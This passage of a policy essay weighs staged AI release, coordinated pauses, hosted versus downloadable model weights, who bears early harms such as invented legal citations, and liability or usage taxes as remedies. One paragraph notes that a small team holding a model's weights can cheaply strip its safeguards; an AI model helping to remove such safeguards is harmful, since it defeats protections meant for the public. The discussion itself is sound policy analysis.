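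This is why the companies keep asking for rules that bind everyone. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause in development only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

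Competition limits delay less than this suggests when the danger comes from a specific ability. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale but limited its hacking abilities to vetted partners. A company that holds back one ability loses fewer customers than one that holds back the whole model, so it can wait longer. It still loses its lead when a competitor offers the same ability to everyone.

Models that people can download are a harder case because nobody can recall the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once they are on thousands of private machines. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June. Hosted models are therefore closer to Gans's reversible case, while downloadable models are closer to the irreversible case, where both economic models support some caution.

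Bernardi and colleagues add that a small team with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, and that some developers leave safeguards out on purpose. Developers who plan to restrict weights can also lose control of them. Meta gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, and within a week somebody had put it online.

Open release also has benefits, including independent scrutiny and less power in the hands of a few companies, as Bernardi and colleagues note. Sacks warned that Amodei's plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen answered that safety advocates worry about exactly those models, because people can download and alter them. A rule that binds only the strongest laboratories would give the public time before each new ability appears, but it would offer no protection once a free copy exists, when only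 adaptation helps.

### Who pays for the lesson

Critics of gradual release object that it makes the public bear the harm so that institutions can learn. That is a fair description. A lawyer's client, a student whom a teacher wrongly accused, and the volunteers who read the false reports sent to curl were all harmed while others learned, and none of them had agreed to it. Meanwhile, the developer earned money from the product.

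Gans's model can't answer this, because its planner adds up everybody's gains and losses regardless of who gets which. The planner accepts the loss in the first period in exchange for information. The 0.3 months in the simpler arithmetic has the same defect. It looks small because it is an average, but a person who loses a court case through an invented citation bears the whole loss, not 5% of it.

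Medical trials have the same problem and deal with it better. The volunteers know the risk and agree to it, an independent committee can stop the trial, and someone records the results. ChatGPT's release met none of these conditions for the people it affected indirectly. If a release is meant to help institutions learn, someone should at least record the results, but nobody had arranged to count invented citations, for example, until Charlotin started a database in April 2025.

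Developers can reply that the public would have borne the harm anyway, because another company would have released a similar model within months, and a later, stronger one might have done more damage on its first day. This is a serious argument where early exposure produces a safeguard, as it did at Deezer. It is much weaker where institutions met the problem and didn't solve it, because the public then suffered the early harm and was still unprotected afterward.

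Institutions can often learn with less harm than a release would cause. Weiss showed officials the gap in their website and withdrew the fake comments, and Chinese farmers learned from imaginary disasters in an insurance game. A court could send its own staff a hundred briefs containing false citations, and a school could mix machine-written essays into a pile for marking. Tests like these would raise *r* with almost no harm to the public. They can't replace real use entirely, because they don't show how people will behave outside the test, but they would have revealed all the harms from machine-written text.

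Compensation is the remaining option. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through an approval system. The European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Strict liability makes a company pay for the damage its defective product causes even if it wasn't careless, which gives developers a reason to consider harms that Acemoglu and Lensman expect them to ignore.

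Liability works best when one person suffers a large loss and can trace it to one product, but much of the harm from machine-written text is small or hard to price. Courts spent hours on invented cases, teachers stopped trusting essays, and Clarkesworld closed to new writers for a time. Suing the chatbot's maker over any of these losses would have cost more than it could recover. Acemoglu and Lensman prefer a tax on use where regulators know enough to set one, and such a tax could collect money for these losses without a lawsuit. The government would then have to spend the money on the schools and courts that have to adapt, and their model doesn't guarantee that it would.
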